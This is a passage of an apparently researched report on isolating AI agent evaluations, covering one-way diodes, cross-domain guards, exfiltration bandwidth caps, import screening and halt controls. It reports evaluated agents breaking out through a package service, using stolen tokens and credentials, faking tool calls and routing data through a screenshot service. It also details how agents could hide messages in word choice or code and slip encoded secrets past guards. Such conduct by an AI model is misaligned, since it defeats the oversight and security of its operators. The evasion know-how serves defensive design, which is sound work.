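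These rules rely heavily on labels, which are only as reliable as whoever applies them. A government employee who mislabels a document risks discipline or prosecution, but an agent could mark anything as routine. In an evaluation, a program outside the agent's control would therefore have to apply the labels. Signatures are limited in a similar way, because they can show that nobody altered a log after it was signed, but not whether the agent had faked a tool call before then.

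### New Zealand's requirements for diodes

GCSB's *Diodes* (2025) sets minimum requirements for one-way links between networks at the same or different classification levels.

| More classified network | Other network | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Unclassified or Restricted | EAL2 or a Protection Profile |
| Confidential | Unclassified up to Confidential | High assurance |
| Secret | Unclassified up to Secret | High assurance |
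| Top Secret | Unclassified up to Top Secret | High assurance |

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a rating from 1 to 7 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. At EAL2, evaluators test the product and examine its basic design. At EAL4, they study the design more closely and look at some of the code. A Protection Profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product. "High assurance" generally means a more demanding evaluation by a government agency.

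New Zealand adds a rule for networks that only its citizens may see. A diode between such a network and a foreign one must meet the requirement in the table and reach at least EAL4.

No row covers a sandbox for AI agents, so an evaluator must decide which classification is comparable. If the isolated side holds the weights of a leading model, the evaluator should expect state attackers, so high assurance seems the natural choice. A sandbox that only runs commands for a model hosted elsewhere might need less. The $70 link that Story and den Besten built stops light travelling backwards just as a certified product does, but it would not meet even the lowest requirement without an evaluation. The evaluation gives the buyer evidence that the product works that way and that the manufacturer has not left another path inside it.

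A high rating for the diode does not cover the data that crosses it. Guards need their own assessment, which is harder because they can fail in far more ways. In the UK, laboratories assess products against NCSC's principles. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes one such assessment. Acubed IT's chief executive says it made the product stronger, but NCC Group, which did the testing, published the case study partly to promote its services.

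### How the United States approves a guard

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the US requirements under its Raise the Bar programme. The vendor Green Hills Software dates the first version to 2018. It also says a January 2022 White House memorandum required agencies with guards on national security systems to report their progress and any lack of funds that prevented compliance.

NSA's public page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* says the programme aims to improve how developers design guards, how laboratories assess them and how agencies use them. The office in charge keeps its detailed standards on restricted government networks, so outsiders can't learn most of what a guard must do to pass. According to Adam, the office updates the requirements every year and has a separate document for diodes and one-way taps.

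The Defense Department can deploy a guard only if it is on the office's approved list, though the most sensitive networks may have a different approval process. Laboratories first test every feature, including those the customer doesn't intend to use. Staff then test the guard where it will operate. Once it is running, it needs regular patches, active monitoring and a new accreditation every year. A laboratory also has to test any changes the developer makes to the product.

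The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that its X-ARBITOR transfer system went through months of laboratory assessment before joining the list. Adam estimates that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and advises agencies to buy one instead because an existing product will probably work, either as it is or with new rules and data descriptions. NIST, however, says ordinary commercial products generally lack these advanced filters. Both statements can be true if "ordinary" means firewalls and similar equipment, since several vendors sell specialised guards.

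The UK, like the US, has used central control of this kind. The Ministry of Defence's *Rule 9*, since withdrawn, made one team responsible for the design of high-threat connections between the ministry's networks and others.

An AI developer would probably do best to take an existing guard and write rules for its agents' logs. That could still be a lot of work, because evaluation software changes often. If a new version added one field to each record, a strict guard would block every record until someone updated the rules. A private company could update them the same day, because the US approval process does not bind it, but the guard would then be running rules that no independent laboratory had tested.

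A private company might also struggle to find out which guards have passed. In *Birds of a Feather*, a talk for staff of US national laboratories, Bachicha (2022) says that NSA's office lists compliant products on its website, while NIST gives an email address for enquiries. A buyer without access to the government networks may have to rely on vendors' announcements.

### Deployments, delays and audits

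In June 2025, the US Defense Information Systems Agency announced that it could use a cross-domain system made by Amazon Web Services to move software between an unclassified and a classified development environment. Mohseni (2025) writes in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that the agency's users previously often had to burn data to CDs and carry them across. Mohseni describes the new process as faster but gives no times. The announcement shows that a government agency is willing to send code through an automated system, even though code is much harder to check than a position report.

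Published figures on human review come from a slower kind of release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, sends draft reports to the Defense Department to check for sensitive or classified content before publication. The department had 30 days for each check, but its sensitivity reviews took 54 days on average and its security reviews took 74. Reviewing a short message in a guard's queue would be much quicker, but the figures show how long a release can wait when it depends on people who may have other work.

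Agencies can also slow sharing by classifying too much. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing command and control data. An evaluator that marked every transcript as sensitive would have the same problem, no matter how well its guard worked.

Published audits describe failures around classified networks more often than failures of guards. The Defense Department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2019), found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had not corrected earlier problems at access points to the department's secret network. They had no process to check that forms authorising users were complete and accurate, or that users had taken the required annual security training. DoD OIG (2025) reviewed the department's information security policies and summarised seven reports from 2021 to 2024. The inspector general issued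 a separate report on the Secretary of Defense's reported use of a commercial messaging application for official business, and guards cannot check messages typed into a phone.

The public record therefore doesn't show how often guards let through something they should have stopped. Adam lists theft of data, malicious insiders and accidental release among the risks, but doesn't say how often any of them has happened. NSA's office researches threats to guards, but its detailed library is on restricted networks, so a lack of published failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. Agencies have test results that outsiders don't, and they keep using guards. That is some evidence that guards are reliable, though mostly for the formatted messages and documents that governments send.

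### Checking an agent's events

Some of a monitoring stream resembles the position report. A program outside the sandbox could send a short record each time an agent used a tool, with one of 8 event types, one of 16 tool names, a success or failure, and one of 16 bands for how long the tool took. The number of possible records is

8 × 16 × 2 × 16 = 4,096 = 2¹².

Each record can therefore carry at most 12 bits, whatever the agent does. An agent could still signal by choosing which tool to use or how long to run it, so a strict format limits the size of a hidden message but doesn't rule one out. The timing of the records could carry additional information unless the guard sends them on a fixed schedule. In ten seconds, the same agent might write 1,000 tokens, or about 32,000 bits of text. Most of those bits are ordinary language, but a guard can't determine how many carry a hidden message.

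Such records would have been somewhat useful in July, because request counts could have shown traffic building up before OpenAI's package service went offline. But a record like "shell command, succeeded, two seconds" could describe an agent listing a directory or breaking into a server. Event records would also have omitted the free-text remark in which the agent called its own use of a stolen token "arguably unauthorized".

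### Hidden messages in text, code and images

An agent can hide a message in normal-looking text through its choice of words. For example, it could use "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1, with similar pairs for other words. If it has one such choice every 20 tokens and writes 100 tokens a second, it can send 5 bits a second, which is enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about 51 seconds.

Better filters cannot completely prevent hidden messages. As long as the rules accept two ways of saying the same thing, the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden information. To exclude every hidden message, the guard would have to allow only one wording for each meaning, which would rule out free-form text. NIST's control on cleaning data reflects this limit by aiming only to "minimize" hidden messages.

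Rewriting the text closes some channels. A guard can delete invisible characters, standardise spacing and replace lookalike letters with ordinary ones. It could also have another model paraphrase everything, which would scramble a code based on synonyms but might preserve one based on ideas, such as which of two examples the agent mentions first. Paraphrasing would also damage the evidence, since researchers who suspect an agent of deception need to know exactly what it wrote.

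A guard can also parse a program, remove the comments and print it again in a standard layout, but the variable names and the order of functions can still carry a hidden message. The visible content may be more dangerous. Agents in hacking tests write working attacks, and OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. A transcript that explained such a flaw would be useful to criminals even if it contained no hidden message. A filter for known attack code would probably miss a new attack.

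Images can hide data in colour changes too small for people to see. Shrinking and recompressing a screenshot destroys many of these hidden messages, but not reliably all of them. File formats provide more places to hide data. NSA published one guide to inspecting and cleaning the information that cameras attach to photographs and another for one military format for biometric records, but has since archived both. If an agent works in a terminal, the evaluator can avoid many of these problems by sending the terminal's text instead of pictures of it.

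A guard is better at catching accidental leaks than deliberate ones. Some of the cloud secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July could easily have ended up in transcripts. Credentials often have a recognisable form, so a guard can mask them before the text leaves, and researchers lose little by not seeing them. But an agent could deliberately get a credential past the guard by encoding it first. NIST advises treating encoded data that filters cannot recognise like encrypted data, which can mean blocking it. However, hacking tests normally involve encoded data, so blocking all of it would leave large gaps in the record.

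The risk from hidden messages depends on what the agent knows and who is reading. If the sandbox holds no weights or valuable secrets, the agent has little to steal. A message also needs a recipient who knows the code. Trusted researchers reading the stream on a closed network would not act on a message they could not see. The risk grows if outsiders can obtain the logs, or if the monitor is another copy of the same model, which might recognise a code the two copies never explicitly agreed on.

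### Human review at an agent's speed

In government practice, a person reviews difficult text, but agents write too quickly for that. A person who reads 250 words a minute reads about 5.6 tokens a second. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would need 18 people reading without a break, and 1,000 such agents would need 18,000. These reviewers would have no time to think about the text or look anything up.

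If people reviewed only the passages that software flags, a well-hidden message would look ordinary to the filters and pass without review. People are also poor at spotting hidden data without technical help. Random samples, like those GCSB requires of agencies that don't audit their complete logs monthly, would give reviewers a chance to notice problems the filters missed. Because this review would happen after the text had left, it could help investigators but would not prevent the release.

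Holding all text until someone had read it would prevent live observation. An evaluator could still release the event records immediately and the text later, and that delay might be acceptable for a test that involved weights or dangerous new attacks. For most tests, accepting that text can carry hidden messages and controlling who receives it would probably be better. Limits on the total volume can restrict how much information those messages carry.

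### Hazards to software and readers

A monitoring stream is an export for the sandbox and an import for the researchers' network, so it needs checks for both. On the researchers' side, the main concern is data that can compromise the software that opens it. A malformed record can exploit a bug in the viewer. Even well-formed text can be dangerous, because a terminal may treat certain characters as instructions and a web page may run a script embedded in a log.

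Defences against malicious content are stronger than those against hidden messages. For classified networks, GCSB requires agencies to filter imported data for malicious and active content, and advises them to convert the data to another format, which can destroy most of that content. A guard can reject records that don't match their specification, reduce the rest to plain text and write new records from that text, so the viewer never handles the agent's original bytes. The guard can do this without interpreting what the agent meant.

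A blocked record might be the one researchers need to see, since an agent could have produced it while attempting an attack. NIST allows a guard to quarantine such data instead of discarding it. The guard could keep the original on the evaluation side and send researchers a fixed-format notice stating which agent's record it withheld and when.

The guard is itself a target because it has to read hostile data before any other component does. Adam counts guards among the high-value targets for attackers. Transfer systems typically have processing software on both sides of a one-way link, which limits the damage from a compromise. An agent that took over the software on the sending side could switch off the filters there, but it would get no replies over the link, and its data would still have to pass through the filters on the receiving side.

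Filters of this kind do not protect the people and models that read the text. Text can mislead an automated monitor, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available methods for detecting such content insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An agent can also try to influence people, as one did in AISI's exercise by pressuring a project maintainer. A false but persuasive explanation for a suspicious command can satisfy every rule about format, length and forbidden words. The first person to read it would be the human reviewer in the guard's fifth step, who has the authority to release it.

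## Limiting how much can leave through the monitoring stream

A one-way monitoring link sends data out of the sandbox, so an intruder or agent that takes over the machine feeding the link can send stolen data in place of the logs, and the hardware will deliver it. Guards may catch some of this, but they can't keep hidden messages out of free text. A cap on the link's speed limits the loss whatever the data looks like. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

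The cap has to cover all outgoing connections together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte file, that is only 100 megabytes per server.

### The cap in the draft SL5 Standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 to make SL5 achievable for AI developers by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, data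 centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The enclaves that hold the weights also contain the systems that work directly with the weights, such as those that train and run the model. These enclaves execute only code that the developer has tested and signed. Agents' experiments run outside the enclaves, so a model's commands have to cross an enclave's boundary before a sandbox can execute them.

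Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, calls for a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, since an intruder could change a limit set in software. Developers should also account for the bandwidth they use and look for hidden data, but the limit is meant to hold even if those measures fail. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, since it depends on the model's size and how long a theft would have to take to be impractical.

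The control works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. Otherwise, the developer needs different controls. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example write about 35 gigabytes of text a day, so this condition holds for a one-terabyte model in a test lasting a few hours. After a month, however, the text would be about as large as the weights.

The draft bans all connections between the developer's isolated network and external networks, so it would not allow a live feed to an outside institute at any speed. Researchers could watch from a remote office only if the office was part of the isolated network and met the same physical security rules. An evaluator with looser requirements could adopt the cap without the ban.

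The cap would slow an agent copying out its own weights as much as it would slow a foreign spy stealing them. But an agent may want to send something far smaller than its weights. The draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI.

### How long a theft would take

Ignoring overhead, the time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed of the link. A one-terabyte weight file contains 8 trillion bits. On a gigabit link, it takes

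8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

With a cap of 3.2 megabits a second, just enough for the text of 1,000 agents, it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ (3.2 × 10⁶) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A much lower cap on the data rate makes a model take much longer to copy. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the AI research institute MIRI estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take over three years to copy at 5 kilobits a second. The estimate is for hidden channels out of data centres that inspectors monitor under an international agreement. MIRI argues that tolerating a small leak is far cheaper than trying to prevent every leak.

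| What leaves | 1 gigabit a second | 3.2 megabits a second | 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte weight file | 2.2 hours | 29 days | 51 years |
| 70-billion-parameter model, one byte each | 9 minutes | 2 days | 3.5 years |
| Exploit or research idea, 4 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 0.01 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Password, 16 characters | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | 0.03 seconds |

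A link running at 5 kilobits a second could carry the uncompressed text of only one of the example's agents.

Whether 29 days is long enough depends on how likely staff are to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) uses a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the attack each day. A theft lasting *T* days then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At the paper's assumed detection rate of 0.1% a day, a 29-day theft would succeed 97% of the time, compared with 23% at a rate of 5% a day. A cap gives staff more time to notice a theft, but this helps little if they aren't looking for one.

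Protection against data loss also makes the cap less strict, because an operator who sends every block twice needs 6.4 megabits a second for the same text. A thief who sends each block only once could use all of that capacity and finish in about two weeks.

### Compression helps both sides

These times assume the thief sends the whole file. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights much more than a company running the model would, because the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they count as 16-fold compression, and then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

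A model with 7 billion parameters lost more, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, though it got much less retraining. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps 100-fold, but they did not fully test how well the largest ones worked after compression.

With 16-fold compression, the one-terabyte file would shrink to 62.5 gigabytes and could leave in under two days at 3.2 megabits a second. With 100-fold compression, it would take about seven hours. Compression would help less if the developer already stored the weights in a compact form.

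To make the theft take a year despite 16-fold compression, the cap would have to be about

(8 × 10¹² ÷ 16) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 16,000 bits a second.

That is enough for the plain text of five agents. Defenders can fit in more by compressing the text, which ordinary programs can usually reduce to about a third of its size. In 2026 tests, Rinberg and colleagues compressed text further by using a language model to predict each token, so that the sender transmitted only what the model could not predict. With a model adapted to the topic, they needed roughly 1.5 bits a token, compared with about 32 for plain text. At that rate, the same cap could carry the text of about 100 agents.

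Those tests used chatbot conversations, and agents' logs may compress less well. Encrypted or random output from a command would hardly shrink. The sender and receiver also have to compute exactly the same predictions, because a tiny numerical difference can make the rest of a message unreadable. A packet lost on the one-way link could also make the rest unreadable.

### Why small secrets still get out

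No practical cap protects a password, a working exploit or a research idea, because each can fit in a few kilobytes. Delaying a 4-kilobyte file for a year would require limiting the link to one bit every 16 minutes.

Even short messages can be useful to agents. To illustrate how its agents had communicated during training, OpenAI gives a hypothetical message hidden in a web address. In the message, one agent shares the answer to a test question and asks for another. The message has fewer than 50 characters and would cross a 5-kilobit-per-second link in under a tenth of a second.

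Inspection can keep the amount of hidden data in a stream well below the cap. A compromised server that runs a model can hide data by choosing between plausible next tokens. To detect this, a trusted server repeats the calculation with the same prompt and the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and checks whether it gets the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this method could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

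Harmless differences between computers also change some tokens, so a careful attacker can hide changes among them. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combined evidence from many responses. On four models, they always detected an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. On one of the models, an attacker who knew the seed could hide about 0.03 bits per token and remain undetected after 250 responses.

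At that rate, the text of 1,000 agents would carry 3,000 hidden bits a second, and leaking a one-terabyte file would take about 85 years. But one agent's text could carry a 256-bit encryption key in under 90 seconds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such slow leaks may be tolerable for model weights but still allow the theft of small secrets.

This method checks for tampering with the server, so it can miss information that the model leaks through its own output. If an agent hides a password in its wording, an untampered server repeating the calculation will produce the same wording.

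### Checking the volume

New Zealand's GCSB manual recommends, but does not require, that agencies using a diode for a one-way gateway monitor the volume of data crossing it, because a sudden change may indicate malicious activity. OpenAI now also has volume-based detection on approved connections out of its research clusters.

Volume checks work better on predictable industrial traffic than on an agent's output, which can jump for innocent reasons, such as printing a large file. An evaluator would have to allow for wide variation, and a thief could stay within it. Adding 1% to a stream of 3.2 megabits per second would give the thief 32 kilobits per second, enough to remove a one-terabyte file in about eight years, or about six months with 16-fold compression. A thief who replaced genuine logs with stolen data could go faster without changing the total volume.

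If the transfer software adds filler, as pydiode does, the volume on the fibre never changes, so the operator has to measure the data before the software adds the filler.

### Removing the reasoning text

The lower the cap, the less observers can see. At 3.2 megabits a second, a 10-megabyte command output would occupy the whole link for 25 seconds, delaying everything behind it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing outputs inside the enclave before sending them out. Their examples include combining results, extracting only the necessary information and "stripping thinking tokens" (removing the model's reasoning text).

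If reasoning made up 90% of the agents' text, removing it would allow a cap one tenth as high, and stealing the uncompressed one-terabyte file would take about 290 days instead of 29. But the reasoning is also some of the best evidence of what an agent intends, as it was in July, and OpenAI's monitors depend on it. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from past training runs, it found that cheating had increased as training went on.

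The two approaches are compatible if the developer keeps the reasoning inside the enclave and runs its monitors there. The draft suggests removing reasoning only from what leaves the enclave, so the developer can still read it, but outside researchers would lose access.

Sending summaries may reduce the amount of data less than expected. When Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its solutions to maths problems as briefly as possible, the text became about four times shorter. But once both versions were compressed, the rewrite was still about half the size of the original, because the rewriting had mostly removed predictable phrases that compress well anyway. A summary for monitoring could leave out much more than a maths solution can, but then researchers would depend even more on the model that wrote it.

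### Sending only alerts

Another option is to run automated monitors on the full record inside and export only their alerts. If each of 1,000 agents triggered one 100-byte alert a minute, the stream would need about 13 kilobits a second. That is below the cap of 16 kilobits a second, at which stealing even the compressed weight file would take a year. In an SL5 enclave, the developer would have to test and sign each new version of the monitoring software, which could delay improvements.

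Remote researchers would no longer see the agent's reasoning, its exact commands or the events before an alert. If they received an alert that an agent was scanning a network, they could not judge whether the scan was part of the test. OpenAI's staff had to make that judgement on 27 June, and outside researchers with only an alert would have had little basis to disagree with them.

They would also miss anything the monitor failed to flag. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, while using a long-running model internally, the company observed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not covered. It then paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A monitor built around known failures could easily have sent no alert about the new ones. From outside, that silence would look the same as if the agent had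 behaved well or had manipulated the monitor.

Investigators also could not answer many of their questions about an incident from alerts alone. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning changed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether copies of the model colluded. Wijk and colleagues found the faked tool calls at OpenAI because they could examine transcripts, including ones that nobody had flagged.

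Developers can give outsiders that kind of access without a faster link by inviting them to work on site, as OpenAI did for six days. That visit came after the attack, too late to inform any decision about stopping the run. For live oversight, a developer could let a few independent researchers read the full stream inside the facility while others received alerts elsewhere. The researchers inside could notice what the monitor missed, but whatever they remembered or wrote down could leave with them, and a few kilobytes of notes can hold a password or an exploit.

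## Sending in software, instructions and stop orders

An outward one-way link can carry the record of an evaluation to observers, but anything sent into the sandbox needs another route. Before a test starts, someone has to supply the model, the tasks and the software that the agents will use. During the test, staff may want to add a missing package, correct a broken task or stop the run.

### Where the model runs

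Evaluators often reach a model through its developer's online interface. If an agent acts every ten seconds, the program that relays its tool calls exchanges messages with the developer's servers 8,640 times a day. This connection must carry data both ways throughout the test, so a diode on the monitoring stream does not make the evaluation's boundary one-way.

A firewall can restrict the connection to the developer's address, but an agent that took over the relaying program could still try to attack the developer's servers, the way OpenAI's agents attacked the package service.

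A boundary around the sandbox alone would have to let commands in and results out, so a strictly one-way boundary has to enclose the model, the relaying program and the sandbox together. An outside evaluator then needs either a copy of the model's weights or a place to work inside the developer's facility.

Developers have reasons not to hand over a copy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that a model's owner wants to keep the weights secret without having to trust the model's host. But running the model requires full access to the weights, because computing on encrypted data is not yet practical for large models.

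NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips involved, proposes a partial solution in which the developer delivers the model encrypted and the hardware proves that it is running approved software in a protected environment. The developer keeps control of the weights, and the customer controls which inputs enter and where the outputs go. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the host computer's processor, and that vendors do not claim that commercial products of this kind withstand physical attacks. A developer would therefore still have to trust the evaluator's building security and staff to some extent.

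### Models on classified networks

Developers have already placed leading models inside closed government networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine.

Keating (2026) reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. In passages that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, Keating adds that moving Venado to the secure network cut off some scientific projects that were using it. The laboratory planned two new supercomputers partly for that reason, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

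Such deployments have since become common. In May 2026, the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI products on its classified networks.

Operators of closed networks can also replace a model, though not quickly. The Defense Department relied on Anthropic's models until they fell out over limits on military use. By September, officials had moved about 90% of the classified work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). They had finished the part involving Palantir, a major military software supplier, months earlier.

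A model on a classified network still needs software updates and people from outside. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company runs its own safety systems in the deployment and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that this includes running and updating classifiers, the programs that check how people use the model.

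These examples show that a developer will sometimes let a model run inside someone else's boundary, but they are weaker evidence about isolating an untrusted agent. Classified networks carry two-way traffic between their own users and machines, and the users at Los Alamos wanted o3's help with research. An evaluator would have to assume that the model might attack the network around it.

### Screening what comes in

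The draft SL5 Standard sets out how a developer should import data into an isolated network. Under its version of NIST's control AC-4, a new software package would enter roughly like this:

1. Staff place the package in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated tools examine it for adversarial content. This includes data meant to corrupt a model's training, "jailbreaks" that try to make a model ignore its restrictions, and inputs altered to cause mistakes. Higher-risk material, such as code for the facility's own infrastructure, faces stricter thresholds.
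3. If the package passes, the transfer system lets it in. If the tools flag it, crash or cannot decide, it goes into quarantine.
4. People review quarantined material before anyone clears or rejects it. An organisation with too much to read may review only a sample large enough to check how well the tools work.

The screening covers any data that an AI model might read, including configuration files, images and test questions. A package that works perfectly could still contain a comment telling the agent to look for a particular file. An outsider could use such a comment to instruct the agent without a live connection to the sandbox. The comment could also target a model that reviews the code before it enters.

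Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliable detection of adversarial content is an unsolved research problem. They require developers to invest in this research but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They also invite proposals for designs that rely less on detection. The draft is inconsistent about human review. Its overview says that all external data should go through both automated detection and human review, but the detailed control requires people to review only quarantined material, so an attack that the detection tools missed could enter without anyone reading it.

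Hacking evaluations are harder to screen because their materials are meant to look dangerous. A task may include a vulnerable program, a working attack for comparison, and an instruction to break into a server. Tools strict enough to catch a real attack would probably flag many legitimate tasks, leaving human reviewers to do most of the screening. Once the agent starts, it writes new code at every step. The draft allows this code to run without full human review, but only in confined environments with limited privileges.

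A digital signature can show who approved an import. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe an AI terminal that runs its model locally, receives data over a one-way link and sends results out through a separate optical channel. The terminal verifies every incoming packet's signature before processing the contents, so unsigned data never reaches the software most likely to have exploitable bugs. They acknowledge that isolation alone would not stop malicious input that arrives through the approved channel, such as a corrupted model update.

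Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed for a patent on parts of the design, also prove that a remote attacker cannot reach the terminal. The proof depends on assuming that the transmitter's operator is trustworthy and on counting a takeover of that operator as a supply-chain attack rather than a remote one. Someone in another country who stole the signing key could still send the terminal harmful data with a valid signature.

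The material sent in before a test includes the agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which can greatly affect its behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assigned task in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline when OpenAI replaced the simpler prompts used for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. Improving the instructions requires no connection during the run. But evaluators testing for dangerous behaviour may not want to suppress it, and OpenAI's agents had already ignored a limit they recognised.

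### How two one-way links form a loop

An evaluator might use one diode to bring software in and another to send the monitoring stream out. Suppose an agent writes in its log that it cannot finish without a certain package. A researcher reads the log, finds the request reasonable and sends the package in. Both diodes have worked correctly, but the agent has made a request to the outside world and received a reply.

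The loop is slow when a person has to close it. The number of exchanges possible during a test is

*n* = *T* ÷ *d*,

where *T* is the length of the test and *d* is the time from a request to its reply. In a three-day test, staff who approve imports once a day allow three exchanges, and staff who do so every hour allow 72. If a program reads the stream and sends in missing packages within ten seconds, the agent gets 25,920 exchanges. At that speed, the two links work much like OpenAI's package service.

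A slow loop mainly limits trial and error. The agents that broke out through the package service could try a request, study the response and adjust the next one. At one exchange a day, that process could take weeks. But an agent that needs only one thing, such as a password or a package with a useful flaw, might get it in a single exchange. Restricting staff to a list of packages screened in advance would help. The choice of one package from a list of 1,024 gives the agent at most 10 bits of information, plus anything it can infer from the timing.

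The loop can pass through systems that nobody thinks of as connected. In July, one of OpenAI's evaluation runs combined a public web-testing service with another company's screenshot service. It put a small program in a very long web address and requested a screenshot of the page. The screenshot service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from other sites and displayed it on the page. OpenAI reports that the run then recovered the data from the screenshot, and in one case obtained cloud storage credentials this way. The screenshot service became part of a two-way connection even though it returned only images.

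Researchers and monitoring models can fill the same role if they read the stream and also influence what goes in. An operator can avoid the loop by loading everything before the agent starts and allowing no further imports until the test ends. A missing package or a badly written task would then spoil the run, and staff would have to fix the problem and start again.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

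RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes accepting similar restrictions to protect models from theft and manipulation. It describes facilities that only run trained models and aim to meet Security Level 5. Each facility has strictly separated parts and uses data diodes to restrict flows to one direction. Where the parts have to communicate, they use formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved meet their specifications. Engineers include only the features the facility needs and design them from the overall concept down to the circuits.

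*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, describes choices that closely match the August design. Comer and Young started with a generic data centre and removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". Their version has fixed software and no networking, restricts what people can physically bring in, and keeps few staff on site. Users have to tolerate delays and downtime.

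RAND says operators could build such a centre today with proven technology, but it also recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is more about the components than a finished facility. The draft SL5 Standard is less optimistic, saying that current AI chips fall short of its requirements and that new security features take years to develop. Both views may be right, because a centre with so little connectivity and physical access might depend less on the chips' own security.

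RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The design would only partly suit an agent evaluation. Fixed software works for the servers that run the model, but a hacking test needs a sandbox whose contents change constantly. Delays would also accumulate. If each exchange between the model and a sandbox outside the centre took one minute, a task with 200 steps would take more than three hours. An evaluator could avoid this by putting the sandbox inside the centre, but the agent's untested code would then run in a facility whose security depends largely on not running such code.

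The diodes also can't make the whole centre one-way. A centre that answers questions has to receive them and send back answers, so its users and the model form a loop. One-way links can still separate incoming and outgoing traffic so that different equipment checks each. Formal verification can show that a protocol handles every message as specified, but a correctly delivered message can still be a request for something harmful.

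### Stopping a run

A remote researcher who sees trouble in a run through a one-way stream has to ask staff on site to stop it. The delay depends on whether anyone is available, understands the warning and has the authority to act. The minimal staffing in Comer and Young's design would leave fewer people to call.

Rules to guard against insiders can delay commands further. The draft SL5 Standard requires at least two authorised people to be present in the rooms that hold its protected network, and two people to approve the most sensitive commands. In its explanation of the approval rule, which the draft reproduces, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. Organisations choose which commands the rule covers, so they could let one person stop a run.

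OpenAI is developing company-wide tools that would let responders halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. Staff could then stop thousands of agents working on the same test in separate sandboxes without having to find each one. The tools need a connection to every evaluation they control, so they cannot operate from outside a strictly one-way boundary. They also need protection from the agents, which by 19 July had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security sensors and could have looked for a way to disable a halt system too.

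Automatic controls inside the boundary need no message from outside. Codex's auto-review feature, for example, uses a second model to check any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. The second model can block the call or send it to the user for confirmation. OpenAI did not use auto-review in the July evaluations, but its preliminary experiments suggest that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. However, many legitimate actions in a hacking test look dangerous, so the reviewer could make the test impossible if it is too strict or miss an escape if it is too lenient.

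The table compares the published delays, and assumes that an agent runs one command every ten seconds.

| Arrangement | Delay | Commands from one agent in that time |
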